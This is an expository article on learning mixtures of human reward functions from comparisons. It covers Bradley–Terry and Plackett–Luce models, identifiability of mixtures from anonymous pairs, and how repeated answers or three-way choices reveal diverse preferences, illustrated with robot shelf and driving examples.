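# Learning a mixture of human reward functions from comparisons

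## Reward functions, comparisons and why one reward function may not be enough

Learning a mixture of human reward functions is a method in robotics and machine learning for working out what people want when they want different things. The robot shows someone two or more of its possible behaviours and asks which is best. A statistical model uses many such answers to estimate a reward function, which gives each behaviour a score, and the robot then tries to score well. Most work in the field assumes that all the answers come from one reward function. A mixture model allows several, and estimates them along with the share of answers each accounts for.

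Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use a household task to show why one reward function may not be enough. A Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm, has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some space but is usually used for cooked meals. The middle shelf is for fruit but is already full, so the robot may knock other fruit off it. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. Two users rank the options differently, and neither is mistaken. A method that learns a single reward function can only treat their disagreement as noise.

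### Trajectories, features and rewards

Users judge trajectories. A trajectory, written ξ = (s₀, a₀, …, s_T, a_T), is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a behaviour to its end. In the banana task, it is one complete placing of the banana, which the user watches as a short video clip. A computer needs a more compact description, so the designer chooses features, a list of numbers Φ(ξ) that summarises the trajectory. Myers and colleagues produced 351 trajectories by combining three shelves, three speeds, three grasp points on the banana and 13 positions on the shelf, and described each trajectory with 13 features. Three features mark which shelf the robot used, one records whether it avoided knocking anything down, and the rest encode the speed, grasp and position.

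The reward is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ)

The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in the list ω. The robot can compute the features, but it doesn't know the weights, which represent the person's preferences. For example, a large negative weight on closeness to people means the person wants the robot to keep its distance.

A weighted sum can represent nonlinear preferences if the designer includes nonlinear features. The banana study includes both the speed v, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the product v(1 − v), which is largest at half speed. A positive weight on the product represents a preference for moderate speed, which no weight on v alone could do. The weighted sum is still limited by its features, which someone has to choose in advance. If a user cares about motor noise and no feature measures it, no choice of weights will represent that user properly.

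### Why ask for comparisons

Robots can also learn from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older approach, takes recordings of a person doing the task and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be close to the best possible. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık's 2022 doctoral thesis from Stanford, describes why this often goes wrong with robots. An arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control, so the recording reflects the person's trouble with the controls as well as their preferences. People also do not always demonstrate the behaviour they want from the robot. Bıyık cites a driving study which suggested that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

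A person can pick the better of two clips without being skilled at operating the machine, but a comparison provides less information than a demonstration. A demonstration shows an action for every state along the way, while a pairwise comparison yields at most one bit. Where demonstrations exist, Bıyık would therefore start with them to get a rough picture of what the person wants, then use comparisons to settle the details.

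### From a reward to an answer

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model has to give probabilities. The usual choice for two options is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. If A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the better option has a 73% chance of being chosen. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4.

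Because only the difference in reward matters, the data can fix the rewards only up to an additive constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. In the banana task, adding 5 to the weight of every shelf would change no prediction. With a linear reward, the difference equals ω·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)), so a question teaches the robot nothing about a feature that has the same value in both clips. The size of the weights reflects how consistently the person chooses. Doubling them all keeps the order of preference the same but raises an 88% chance of choosing the preferred option to 98%. Myers and colleagues include this consistency in the weights, while Bıyık's thesis writes it as a separate "rationality coefficient" that multiplies the reward.

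For rankings of more than two trajectories, the Plackett–Luce model repeats the same kind of choice. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on until nothing is left. At each step the chance of picking a trajectory is proportional to exp(R). For three trajectories:

P(ξ₁ first, ξ₂ second, ξ₃ third) = [exp R(ξ₁) / (exp R(ξ₁) + exp R(ξ₂) + exp R(ξ₃))] × [exp R(ξ₂) / (exp R(ξ₂) + exp R(ξ₃))]

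Suppose a user gives the top shelf a reward of 2, the bottom shelf 0 and the middle shelf −2. The top shelf comes first with probability 0.87, and the bottom shelf then ranks above the middle one with probability 0.88, so the full ranking top, bottom, middle has a probability of about 0.76. With only two trajectories, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Both models make assumptions that people can violate. Bradley–Terry implies a consistent order, so it cannot describe someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Plackett–Luce assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. If a user is evenly split between the top and bottom shelves, and a second, nearly identical clip of the top shelf is added, the model gives each clip a probability of one third. The top shelf's total rises from one half to two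 thirds, although the user has had no reason to change their mind. Fang and colleagues note that critics have long called the axiom too restrictive and that researchers keep it largely because it makes the mathematics tractable.

### Several reward functions at once

The mixture adds one step in front. There are M reward functions, here called types, each with its own weights ωₘ. The model first draws a type, with probability αₘ for type m, and that type's reward function then produces the answer by the rules above. The numbers αₘ are the mixing weights, and they sum to 1. For a ranking of K trajectories, with ξ₁ the favourite and ξ_K the last choice:

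P(ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_K) = Σₘ αₘ ∏ᵢ [exp(ωₘ·Φ(ξᵢ)) / Σⱼ≥ᵢ exp(ωₘ·Φ(ξⱼ))]

The robot sees the answer but not which type produced it, so it has to estimate all the weights ωₘ and mixing weights αₘ from the answers alone.

Suppose the answers come from two users. The first, from the ranking example, wants above all to avoid an accident on the full shelf and gives 60% of the answers. The second, who gives the other 40%, believes that fruit belongs with fruit and scores the middle shelf 2, the bottom 0 and the top −2. Asked to choose between top and bottom, the first picks the top 88% of the time and the second 12%, so the pooled answers favour the top in 58% of cases. A single person with a reward difference of only 0.31 would produce the same figure, so this question alone can't distinguish two people with strong, opposite preferences from one person with a weak preference. Full rankings can, because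 the order top, bottom, middle turns up 46% of the time and its exact reverse 31%, and no single Plackett–Luce model can put that much probability on both.

Making a single reward function more flexible does not solve the problem, as Bıyık's thesis illustrates with a traffic example. A car starts an unprotected left turn while a truck hides an oncoming vehicle. An aggressive driver speeds up and clears the junction, a timid one creeps forward and brakes hard, and both avoid the crash that something in between would cause. A nonlinear reward function can score both manoeuvres high and the crash low. But it must still rank one manoeuvre above the other or tie them, so it cannot represent both the people who firmly prefer the first and those who firmly prefer the second. Bıyık reports that Cao and colleagues trained a driving policy to imitate such mixed data directly, and that the policy failed.

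Researchers had already encountered this problem when learning from demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) sorted unlabelled demonstrations into clusters, each with its own reward function. Its example is a driver who drives carefully to the store one day and rushes to a meeting on another.

More recent papers identify the same problem. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrefMoE* that a single reward model, fitted to robot-learning data from annotators who disagree, has to average incompatible signals. They combine several reward models in proportions that depend on the trajectory, whereas the mixture above gives each type a fixed share. In language modelling, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from almost the same equations as that mixture, with human types, linear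 rewards and Bradley–Terry answers, but replaces trajectories with a chatbot's responses. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on who answered and how the designers sampled the questions.

### What a type can stand for

A type in the formula can stand for one user, a group such as timid drivers, or a task. For example, Myers and colleagues also tested their method on people given one of two instructions for flying a simulated lunar lander, without telling the learning algorithm which. This flexibility is one reason not to fit a separate model to each user. Answers are scarce, so each model would have few to learn from, and it still would not capture a usually timid driver whose preferences change when late for work.

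*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) models that driver by treating each mood as a type and adding a rule for moving between moods. Each query is a sequence. The user first watches a clip that sets the scene, such as another car cutting in aggressively, then compares two ways of continuing, and then compares two continuations of the one they chose. The user's mood may change between comparisons. The chance of moving into a given mood depends on the features of what the user has just seen, through a second set of weights that the algorithm also learns. A designer can rule out some changes in advance, such as going directly from defensive to aggressive driving.

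In simulation, with two moods and two comparisons per sequence, the algorithm recovered both reward functions and learned the more frequent mood faster. The study with ten real users gave less clear results. Participants preferred riding in cars that followed the learned rewards to riding in cars that followed distorted versions, so the method had learned something about good driving. But the two learned reward functions were very similar, with average rewards only 6% to 12% apart, and the ratings showed no significant dependence on mood. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for different rewards, and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. The study therefore supports using the method when a driver's moods correspond to different reward functions, but it doesn't establish how often real drivers have such moods.

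### Anonymous comparisons and linked answers

How much a robot can learn about the types depends heavily on whether it can identify which answers came from the same person. An anonymous comparison is a single pairwise answer that the robot cannot connect to any other answer by the same person. Linked answers are two or more answers that the robot can trace to one person and assumes come from one type.

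The two shelf users show the difference. When the same user chooses between top and bottom twice, the answers agree 79% of the time, whichever user it is. When the user is drawn independently for each answer, they agree only 51% of the time. The top shelf gets 58% of the votes overall in both cases, so detecting the extra agreement requires knowing which answers came from the same user.

Real data are often close to anonymous, with few comparisons from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the example of LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two language models. Its January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. A robot in one family's home could collect far more comparisons from each person.

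Several comparisons can be known to come from the same type even if the respondent is anonymous. Myers and colleagues keep the respondent's identity from their algorithm, but each answer in their studies ranks six trajectories, which gives the order of 15 pairs, all from the same type. Knowing who answered, however, does not guarantee that the answers share a type. Aiyer and Shao link answers only within one user and one task, because the same user may want brevity in one task and detail in another. In the work of Basu and colleagues, a person's mood can change even within a single sequence of questions, so their model needs a rule for the transitions.

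### The research aim

Much of this robotics work comes from Dorsa Sadigh's group at Stanford. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced a $250,000 grant to Sadigh. It is one of ten awards listed in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018). In the abstract, published in the institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023), Sadigh proposes to learn a mixture of reward functions from comparisons by a mixed set of people. The learning is active, meaning that the system chooses the questions as well as analysing the answers. Sadigh also proposes to study how well such models generalise, and how robust they are, when a robot has to interact with people safely.

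Myers and colleagues and Basu and colleagues both acknowledge the institute's funding, and their papers concentrate on the first part. Sadigh's reason for the second part, also given in the abstract, is that people in many safety-critical situations behave in ways that the learned reward functions do not easily explain, because the data are missing or because the reward function has the wrong structure.

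## What anonymous pairwise comparisons can and cannot reveal

Suppose a robot has collected enough anonymous comparisons to calculate the exact percentage of answers favouring the first trajectory in every pair. Anonymous answers can provide nothing beyond these percentages. Whether the percentages determine the types and the mixing weights depends on the model, and if they don't, more anonymous comparisons cannot help. With two types, the percentages are nearly always sufficient, but the exceptions include populations that a robot might well meet, especially those in which people want exactly opposite things.

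### Identifiable and generically identifiable

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different probabilities for the data. If two parameter values give the same probabilities, no amount of data can tell them apart. Zhao and Xia (2019) point out in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that no estimation method is guaranteed to converge to the true values when a model is not identifiable.

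No mixture passes this test if it is taken literally, because two harmless ambiguities always remain. The first is the order of the types. Swapping the labels of the cautious and hurried drivers, for example, changes no prediction. Zhao and Xia call this label switching, and they disregard it when defining identifiability. The second is the additive constant in each type's reward, which can be removed by a convention such as setting the first trajectory's reward to 0 for every type.

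Generic identifiability is a weaker property. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, call a model generically identifiable if the parameter values at which identification fails have measure zero. These values are like a line on a sheet of paper, where a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing exactly on the line but can land very close to it. Myers and colleagues do not mention such exceptional values in their definition, but the theorem they rely on allows them. Their conclusion that unlimited rankings would reveal the true parameters therefore also holds only outside a set of measure zero.

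### How opposite preferences cancel

Write σ(d) for the logistic function of a reward difference d, so that σ(2) is 88%. Take a population in which half the people have weights ω and the other half have −ω. A question on which the first group has a reward difference of d has a difference of −d for the second, and the pooled answers favour the first option with probability

½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). Every question comes out at 50%, whatever ω is. The robot can't learn how strongly the two groups disagree, or even what they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the second problem, which they take from earlier work and which fits the shelves well. In one household, half the people like the top and bottom shelves equally and prefer both to the middle one, while the other half prefer the middle shelf to both by the same margin. In another household, half the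 people prefer top to middle and middle to bottom, and the rest have the reverse order, again with equal margins. These are different quarrels, but in both households every pair of shelves splits the answers evenly.

An uneven split reveals more, but not everything. If 75% of people have weights ω and 25% have −ω, the pooled probability is

0.75σ(d) + 0.25(1 − σ(d)) = 0.25 + 0.5σ(d)

In another population, half the people have weights ω and the other half have no preference and toss a coin. Its pooled probability is 0.5σ(d) + 0.5 × 0.5, which is the same expression. Both populations therefore favour the first option equally often on every question, for example 69% of the time when the reward difference is 2. They match because one person with weights ω and one with weights −ω choose each option half the time on average, as two people tossing coins would.

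The two shelf users are an example of this, because each one's rewards are the other's with the signs reversed. The first user gave 60% of the answers and the second gave 40%. From anonymous comparisons, the robot cannot distinguish them from a population in which the first user gives 20% of the answers and people who do not care where the banana goes give the other 80%.

The same cancellation occurs in any model where the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the reward difference, whether or not the curve is logistic. The probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B must add up to 1, so the curve has to be antisymmetric about one half.

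The robot should treat the two populations differently. It can follow ω without making anyone worse off if half the people are indifferent, but if a quarter of them want the opposite, following ω gives that quarter what they like least. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three sensible responses to disagreement: averaging it out as noise, personalising, or asking further and perhaps holding back. It shows that anonymous forced choices cannot determine which response is right. A 50% result is consistent with people who all answer at random, people who are firmly and permanently split, and people who would have said "neither" if the interface had let them. If two such populations produce the same answers, any test that uses only those answers to tell them apart has at least a 50% chance of error on one of them.

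A pooled result slightly off 50% barely narrows the range of possible lasting disagreement between people. Saravanan and colleagues measure this disagreement by scoring the two answers +1 and −1, averaging each person's scores on a question, and computing the variance of those averages across people. The variance is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if the population splits evenly into two groups that always give opposite answers. It could be anywhere from 0 to 0.98 for the question on which the shelf users' pooled answers came out at 58%.

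That analysis treats each question separately and assumes nothing about how answers to different questions relate. But a reward function relates them, since the first shelf user's rewards, for example, determine an answer rate for each of the three pairs of shelves. We can find types in anonymous data only because of this relationship.

### Counting equations for a fixed set of trajectories

In the simplest version of the problem, there are no features, and each type assigns its own reward to each of n trajectories. Asking about only one pair cannot reveal the mixture. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models in a continuous data stream* (2018) describes the equivalent case of two regressions that each contain only a constant. The data then give a single percentage, which is not enough to determine two separate answer rates and a mixing weight.

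With n trajectories there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with one percentage. Once the additive constant is fixed, each of the two types has n − 1 free rewards. The mixing weight adds one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1.

| Trajectories | Percentages available | Unknowns with two types |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 |

With three or four shelves, the unknowns outnumber the equations and infinitely many mixtures fit, so at least five shelves are needed. For M types and n trajectories, the same count gives Mn − 1 unknowns and a minimum of 2M + 1 trajectories, so three types need at least seven. Even with enough equations, the solution may not be unique, because some equations may be redundant and nonlinear equations can have several separate solutions.

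Zhao and Xia prove a theorem covering several kinds of answer. For pairwise comparisons, it implies that a mixture of two or more types is not identifiable, however many items there are. They use counterexamples in which every type is indifferent between all the items except one. Every comparison that leaves out that item then splits 50/50, and every comparison that includes it splits in the same proportion, so the whole dataset reduces to one number.

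Suppose half the people choose the special item 90% of the time and the other half choose it 50% of the time. It wins 70% of its comparisons overall, as it would if the two rates were 80% and 60%. The overall win rate therefore can't distinguish these two populations, even though neither contains groups with opposite preferences that cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable from pairwise comparisons of five or more items, even when the mixing weight is unknown. This had been an open question, and their proof turns it into a question about polynomials. Each reward R becomes a positive score, exp(R), so the first type chooses item i over item j with probability aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ), and the second with probability bᵢ/(bᵢ + bⱼ). Each percentage then gives an equation in the unknown scores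 and the mixing weight, which becomes a polynomial equation after clearing the fractions. The system always has at least two solutions, the true parameters and the same parameters with the types swapped, and the proof must show that there are no others.

Algebraic geometry makes it possible to do this by checking one case. If a suitably chosen set of true parameters gives a system with exactly two solutions, counting complex ones, then almost every other set does too. The choice matters because solutions can disappear to infinity at some parameter values. Zhang and colleagues give the example (1 − tx)x = 0, which has one solution when t = 0 and two for every other t. The second solution, x = 1/t, grows without limit as t approaches 0, so testing only t = 0 would wrongly suggest that there is usually one solution. To rule out such cases, they compute a Gröbner basis, a standard rewriting of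 the system whose coefficients show which parameter values to avoid.

The test case for five items gives them scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one type and 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2 in the other, with a mixing weight of 0.3 on the first type. The algebra program Magma confirmed that the resulting system of equations has exactly two solutions. Larger sets can be handled one item at a time. Once the first five items' scores are known in both types, comparisons between a sixth item and those five give linear equations for its score in each type, and these equations nearly always have a single solution.

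The two theorems are compatible. A single failure is enough to show that a model is not identifiable, and Zhao and Xia construct one from exact ties. Zhang and colleagues show that all such failures take up no volume in the space of parameters. After almost any small change that breaks the ties, the percentages again determine both types.

How reassuring this is depends on the population, because real preferences are not random. If people in a household care only about whether the robot keeps off one particular shelf, they will be close to indifferent between all the others, which is exactly the structure of Zhao and Xia's failure cases. Near such a case the types are identifiable in principle, but the differences in the percentages are so small that detecting them takes a great many answers. The theorem also covers only two types. Zhang and colleagues leave larger numbers to future work,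 and Fang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, still call mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### Linear rewards and the answer curve

Robots usually compute rewards from features, and this changes the problem. Let x be the difference between the features of the two trajectories, Φ(A) − Φ(B). The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers A is

p(x) = Σₘ αₘ σ(ωₘ·x)

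With a single type, this is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. With several types, it is a mixture of logistic regressions, as Li, Zhang and Bing (2026) note in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*. We can call p(x) the answer curve.

The number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of trajectories. In the banana task, two types with 13 weights each and one mixing weight give at most 27 unknowns, while 351 trajectories form 61,425 pairs. If the features vary continuously, the robot can in principle learn the whole curve and use its shape to tell the types apart.

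Suppose trajectories differ in a single feature, say speed, and 60% of people have a weight of 2 on it while 40% have a weight of −4, so the smaller group dislikes speed more than the larger group likes it. When one trajectory is faster by 0.5, only 49% of people prefer it. When it is faster by 1, 54% do, and when it is faster by 3, 60% do. No single linear reward could produce these figures, because the share preferring the faster trajectory would stay on one side of 50% however large the difference in speed. When the difference is small, the minority's stronger preference outweighs the majority's greater numbers. When it is large, nearly everyone answers according to their own preference, so the share approaches the 60% who like speed.

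The general argument starts from the far end of the curve. Pick a direction in the space of features and move along it, so that x = tv with t growing. Type m then has a reward difference of cₘt, where cₘ = ωₘ·v. For large t, the logistic function approaches its limit exponentially:

σ(ct) = 1 − e^(−ct) + e^(−2ct) − … if c is positive

σ(ct) = e^(−|c|t) − e^(−2|c|t) + … if c is negative

The pooled curve is therefore a constant plus a sum of fading exponentials. The slowest-fading exponential belongs to the type with the smallest |c|. Its rate of fading gives |c|, its size gives that type's share, and its sign shows whether the type likes or dislikes the change. Subtracting the type's entire contribution from the curve reveals the next type, and after a finite number of these steps only a constant remains. In the speed example, the first step finds the term −0.6e^(−2t), which gives a weight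 of 2 and a share of 60%, and the second finds the people with a weight of −4.

This gives each type's weights only along one direction. Repeating the procedure for a few slightly different directions shows how each cₘ changes, which gives every entry of ωₘ. The procedure works only if the values of |cₘ| differ. For two types that are neither equal nor exact opposites, they differ in almost every direction. No direction works for exact opposites, because |ω·v| and |−ω·v| are always equal, so the two types' exponentials merge into one.

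If there are finitely many distinct, non-zero types and no two are exact opposites, the answer curve therefore determines them uniquely, and the robot doesn't need to know in advance how many there are. There can also be a type whose reward weights are all zero, made up of people who answer by tossing a coin. As long as opposites are ruled out, this type's share is whatever the other mixing weights leave over. If opposites are allowed, the leftover share could instead consist of equal numbers of people with exactly opposite preferences, whatever those preferences are.

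Li and colleagues prove a similar result for finite mixtures, under conditions that include a "reflection condition." For a wider class of yes-or-no regressions with a known curve, *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) shows that the directions of the weight vectors can be recovered if they are distinct. In comparison data, ω and −ω must count as the same direction, because an even split between them favors neither option in any comparison, whatever ω is.

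If the distribution of weights can take any form, rather than being limited to a few types, anonymous comparisons no longer identify it. Suppose people's weights on speed follow a bell curve centred on zero. For everyone who likes speed, someone else dislikes it equally, so every question splits 50/50 whether preferences are mild or strong. Moving the centre does not solve the problem, because part of the population still has mirror images in the rest, and replacing that part with any other symmetric group would not change any of the results.

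Expanding the curve around x = 0 shows which information is missing. With the averages taken over the whole population,

p(x) = ½ + ¼ average(ω·x) − (1/48) average((ω·x)³) + …

Only odd powers of the weights appear, so the expression includes their average but not the average of their squares, which measures how widely people differ.

The bell curve is a counterexample showing that a well-known theorem from economics can't carry over to pairwise comparisons of the kind described here. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) prove that the distribution of weights in the multinomial logit model, a standard model of how consumers choose between products, is identified without assumptions about its shape, even if the products' characteristics vary only locally. Choices among three or more options lack the symmetry that prevents identification from pairs. If one option has reward u and two others have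 reward 0, the chance of choosing the first is e^u/(e^u + 2), and its expansion does contain a term in u². This is one reason rankings reveal more than pairs do.

### Average reward

A designer might not need to know the types, only which behaviour has the highest average reward across the population. For a fixed list of options, anonymous comparisons can't supply even that. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with two or more options and two or more types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who answered. The proof adds a growing share of indifferent users, who don't change the order of the averages but move every choice percentage towards 50%. Aiyer and Shao cite a similar result for data with one comparison per user, and explain that such data show which option wins more of the pooled choices, but that option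 may not have the higher average reward.

The speed example contains such a conflict. The average weight is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so on average people are better off with the slower trajectory. But with a speed difference of 1, 54% choose the faster one. If the robot asked only that question, it would wrongly conclude that the faster trajectory is better on average.

Continuous features change this, because the first term of the expansion is the average reward difference divided by four. The slope of the answer curve at x = 0 therefore reveals the average weights, even in populations where opposite preferences cancel and the types cannot be identified. A robot would estimate this slope by asking people to compare nearly identical trajectories. In the speed example, a difference of 0.1 means the faster trajectory is chosen 49.0% of the time, which is correctly below one half. But a deviation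 of one percentage point is hard to detect, and adding indifferent people makes it smaller, so the central difficulty in the 2025 proof remains for any limited number of answers.

### How far the case against pairwise comparisons goes

Myers and colleagues justify their use of rankings by claiming that extending methods based on pairwise comparisons to several reward functions is "not possible, i.e. failure cases can be constructed". They cite *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which constructs pairs of different mixtures that produce identical rankings when there are too few items for the number of types.

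The examples of cancellation and ties above confirm the second half of the statement, but the first half does not follow. Failure cases show that a method can't work for every population, but Zhang and colleagues proved a year later that two types are identifiable from pairs in almost every case, given at least five items. Myers and colleagues also assume linear rewards, which constrain the answers further. They hold rankings to a different standard, since their own guarantee for rankings is generic and so has exceptions too. If a generic guarantee is enough, both pairs and rankings can reveal two types.

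There are still other good reasons to use rankings. Anonymous pairs fail for opposed groups, which a robot could easily encounter, and there is no general theorem for three or more types with free rewards. A result that assumes unlimited answers is also little help to a robot that can ask only a few dozen questions.

### Strength of preference or noisy answers

Even in a population with a single type, comparisons cannot separate how strongly people prefer an option from how carefully they answer, because the answers depend only on the product of the reward and Bıyık's rationality coefficient. Someone with a reward difference of 4 and a coefficient of ½ chooses the better option 88% of the time. So does someone who cares less but answers more carefully, with a difference of 2 and a coefficient of 1.

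Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) face this problem in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. In their model, everyone shares one reward function, and people differ only in reliability, which depends on known facts about them such as age or expertise. Reliability is the sum of a fixed part known in advance and a part with unknown weights. The fixed part is needed because otherwise one could double the unknown weights and halve the reward without changing any prediction.

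The model also allows reliability to be negative, for people who tend to pick the worse option. Such a person answers exactly like someone who has the opposite preferences and reports them honestly. So the designer cannot tell from the comparisons whether a type with weights −ω is a group whose wishes deserve respect or a group whose answers should be discarded.

Some kinds of noise change the shape of the answer curve. In the population where half the people follow ω and half toss a coin, 69% choose the option ω favors when the reward difference is 2. A single type with a reward difference of 0.8 would produce the same figure. But when the feature difference doubles, the mixed population reaches only 74%, because the coin-tossers still split evenly, while the single type reaches 83%. The robot can therefore distinguish people who sometimes answer at random, however easy the question, from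 people who make more mistakes when the options are close. It can't tell whether a whole type has strong preferences or answers consistently.

Each answer depends only on the product of reward and consistency, so two types may differ only in how consistently they answer. Weights of ω and 3ω count as two types, and the answer curve separates them, although both groups would choose the same behaviour from any set. Average reward is also affected. Suppose one half of the population would gain as much from option A as the other half would from option B, but the second half answers three times as consistently. The fitted reward differences are then 1 and −3, and B has the higher average only because its supporters answered more consistently. Recording who gave each answer doesn't remove this problem. The designer has to make an assumption, for instance that all types have weight vectors of the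 same length, which treats everyone as equally concerned whether they are or not.

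## How rankings and repeated answers separate the types

Populations that produce identical anonymous comparisons can be distinguishable once each person answers more than once. For example, in two populations from the previous section, 69% of answers favour the same option when the reward difference is 2. In the opposed population, 75% of people have weights ω and 25% have −ω. In the half-random population, half the people have weights ω and the rest answer by coin toss.

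Asking everyone the same question twice separates the two populations. Someone who picks one of the options 88% of the time repeats their answer with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79, whichever option they favor, so 79% of people in the opposed population give the same answer both times. Coin-tossers repeat theirs only half the time, which lowers the figure for the half-random population to 64.5%.

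### Measuring lasting disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues turn this difference into a formula. Their measure of lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance across people of m, a person's average score when the two answers count as +1 and −1. Anonymous answers reveal only μ, the population average of m. Two answers per person, Y₁ and Y₂, are enough to calculate it:

τ = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = average(Y₁Y₂) − μ²

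The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their type, so the product Y₁Y₂ averages m² for each person. Averaging over people gives the mean of m², and subtracting μ² gives the variance of m, which is τ. In the opposed population, Y₁Y₂ is +1 for 79% of people and −1 for the other 21%, so its average is 0.58 and τ is 0.58 − 0.145 = 0.435. In the half-random population, the average is 0.29, so τ is 0.29 − 0.145 = 0.145.

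Two strangers disagree more often than one person contradicts themselves, and the difference between the two rates is exactly τ/2. In the opposed population, strangers disagree 43% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 21% of the time.

Asking each person the same question twice can identify only one of the previous section's three explanations for a 50/50 split. A person's two answers always match if people are firmly divided, but they match half the time both when everyone answers at random and when everyone would rather say "neither" but has to pick. An abstain button separates these last two cases, because only people who would say "neither" use it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, for a given question, repeated answers and abstentions together determine the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of people who would say "neither".

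They confirmed this on simulated answers, using 512 anonymous answers per question and up to 64 answers of each richer kind. But they generated those answers from the model in the theorem, so the experiment could not test whether real people's answers are independent given their type.

The two answers might not be independent, because people may remember what they said the first time. If 41% of the half-random population repeated their first answer from memory, the agreement rate would rise from 64.5% to 79%, and a robot would mistake indifference for firm opposition. A change of type between the two answers has the opposite effect. If a driver calms down in the meantime, for example, the answers agree less often and τ comes out too low. Waiting longer before repeating the question makes people less likely to remember their first answer but more likely to have changed type.

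### From single questions to reward functions

The covariance for a single question shows whether that question divides people, though it does not describe a reward function. It can therefore distinguish the two households from the previous section, whose anonymous answers were all evenly split. In the household that disagrees only about the middle shelf, nobody has a preference between top and bottom, so people who answer that question twice give the same answer only half the time. In the household with two reversed rankings, everyone has a preference between top and bottom, so their repeated answers match more often.

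With linear rewards, repeated answers can determine the reward functions themselves. For a question with feature difference x,

average(Y₁Y₂) = ¼ average((ω·x)²) − (1/24) average((ω·x)⁴) + …

This expression contains only even powers of the weights, whereas the anonymous answer curve contains only odd ones. Together they give the average of every power of ω·x in every direction x, and for a finite number of types those averages determine each type's weights and share. If the features vary continuously, two answers per person are therefore enough to separate any finite number of types, even if some are exact opposites or answer uniformly at random.

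The second question can show different clips. With linear rewards, any pair of clips with the same feature difference is an equivalent question, and new clips make it harder to repeat an answer from memory.

### Choosing a favourite from three

One answer per person is also enough if it is a choice among three options. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply the theorem of Fox and colleagues on consumer choice to human feedback on language models. Each person sees at least three responses and names a favourite. The theorem says that the distribution of weights in the population is then identifiable, whatever its shape, under three further conditions:

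- The averages of ‖ω‖, ‖ω‖² and so on must not grow too fast. The precise requirement is Carleman's condition: if m_l is the average of ‖ω‖ to the power l, the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. Normal distributions satisfy it, and so does any finite number of types.
- The features must vary over an open region that includes the point where every option's features are zero.
- People's weights must be independent of the features they see.

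The proof expands the choice probabilities around the point where all the options are equal. For the example from the previous section, with one option at reward u and two at 0, the expansion is

e^u / (e^u + 2) = 1/3 + (2/9)u + (1/27)u² − (1/81)u³ + …

Every power of u appears, including the even powers that are missing for pairs. Averaging over the population and varying the features gives the average of every power of the weights, and Carleman's condition ensures that only one distribution has those averages. If ω scores an option 2 higher than each of two equal alternatives, 61% of people in the opposed population would choose it, compared with 56% in the half-random population. A single three-way question therefore separates the two populations, but by only 5 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the repeated pair.

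The last two conditions may not hold for a robot. The banana task has only 351 trajectories, and the features that mark the shelf are either 0 or 1, so the features do not fill an open region. If a robot chooses each question using the same person's earlier answers, the features it shows depend on that person's weights, so the analysis has to treat the answers as linked.

Chidambaram and colleagues call pairwise comparisons "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences. Their proof uses a population split equally between ω and −ω. The positive results for pairs in the previous section exclude such populations, so the proof does not contradict them. The argument for comparing three options is much stronger when the distribution of weights can take any form, because pairs then no longer identify that distribution.

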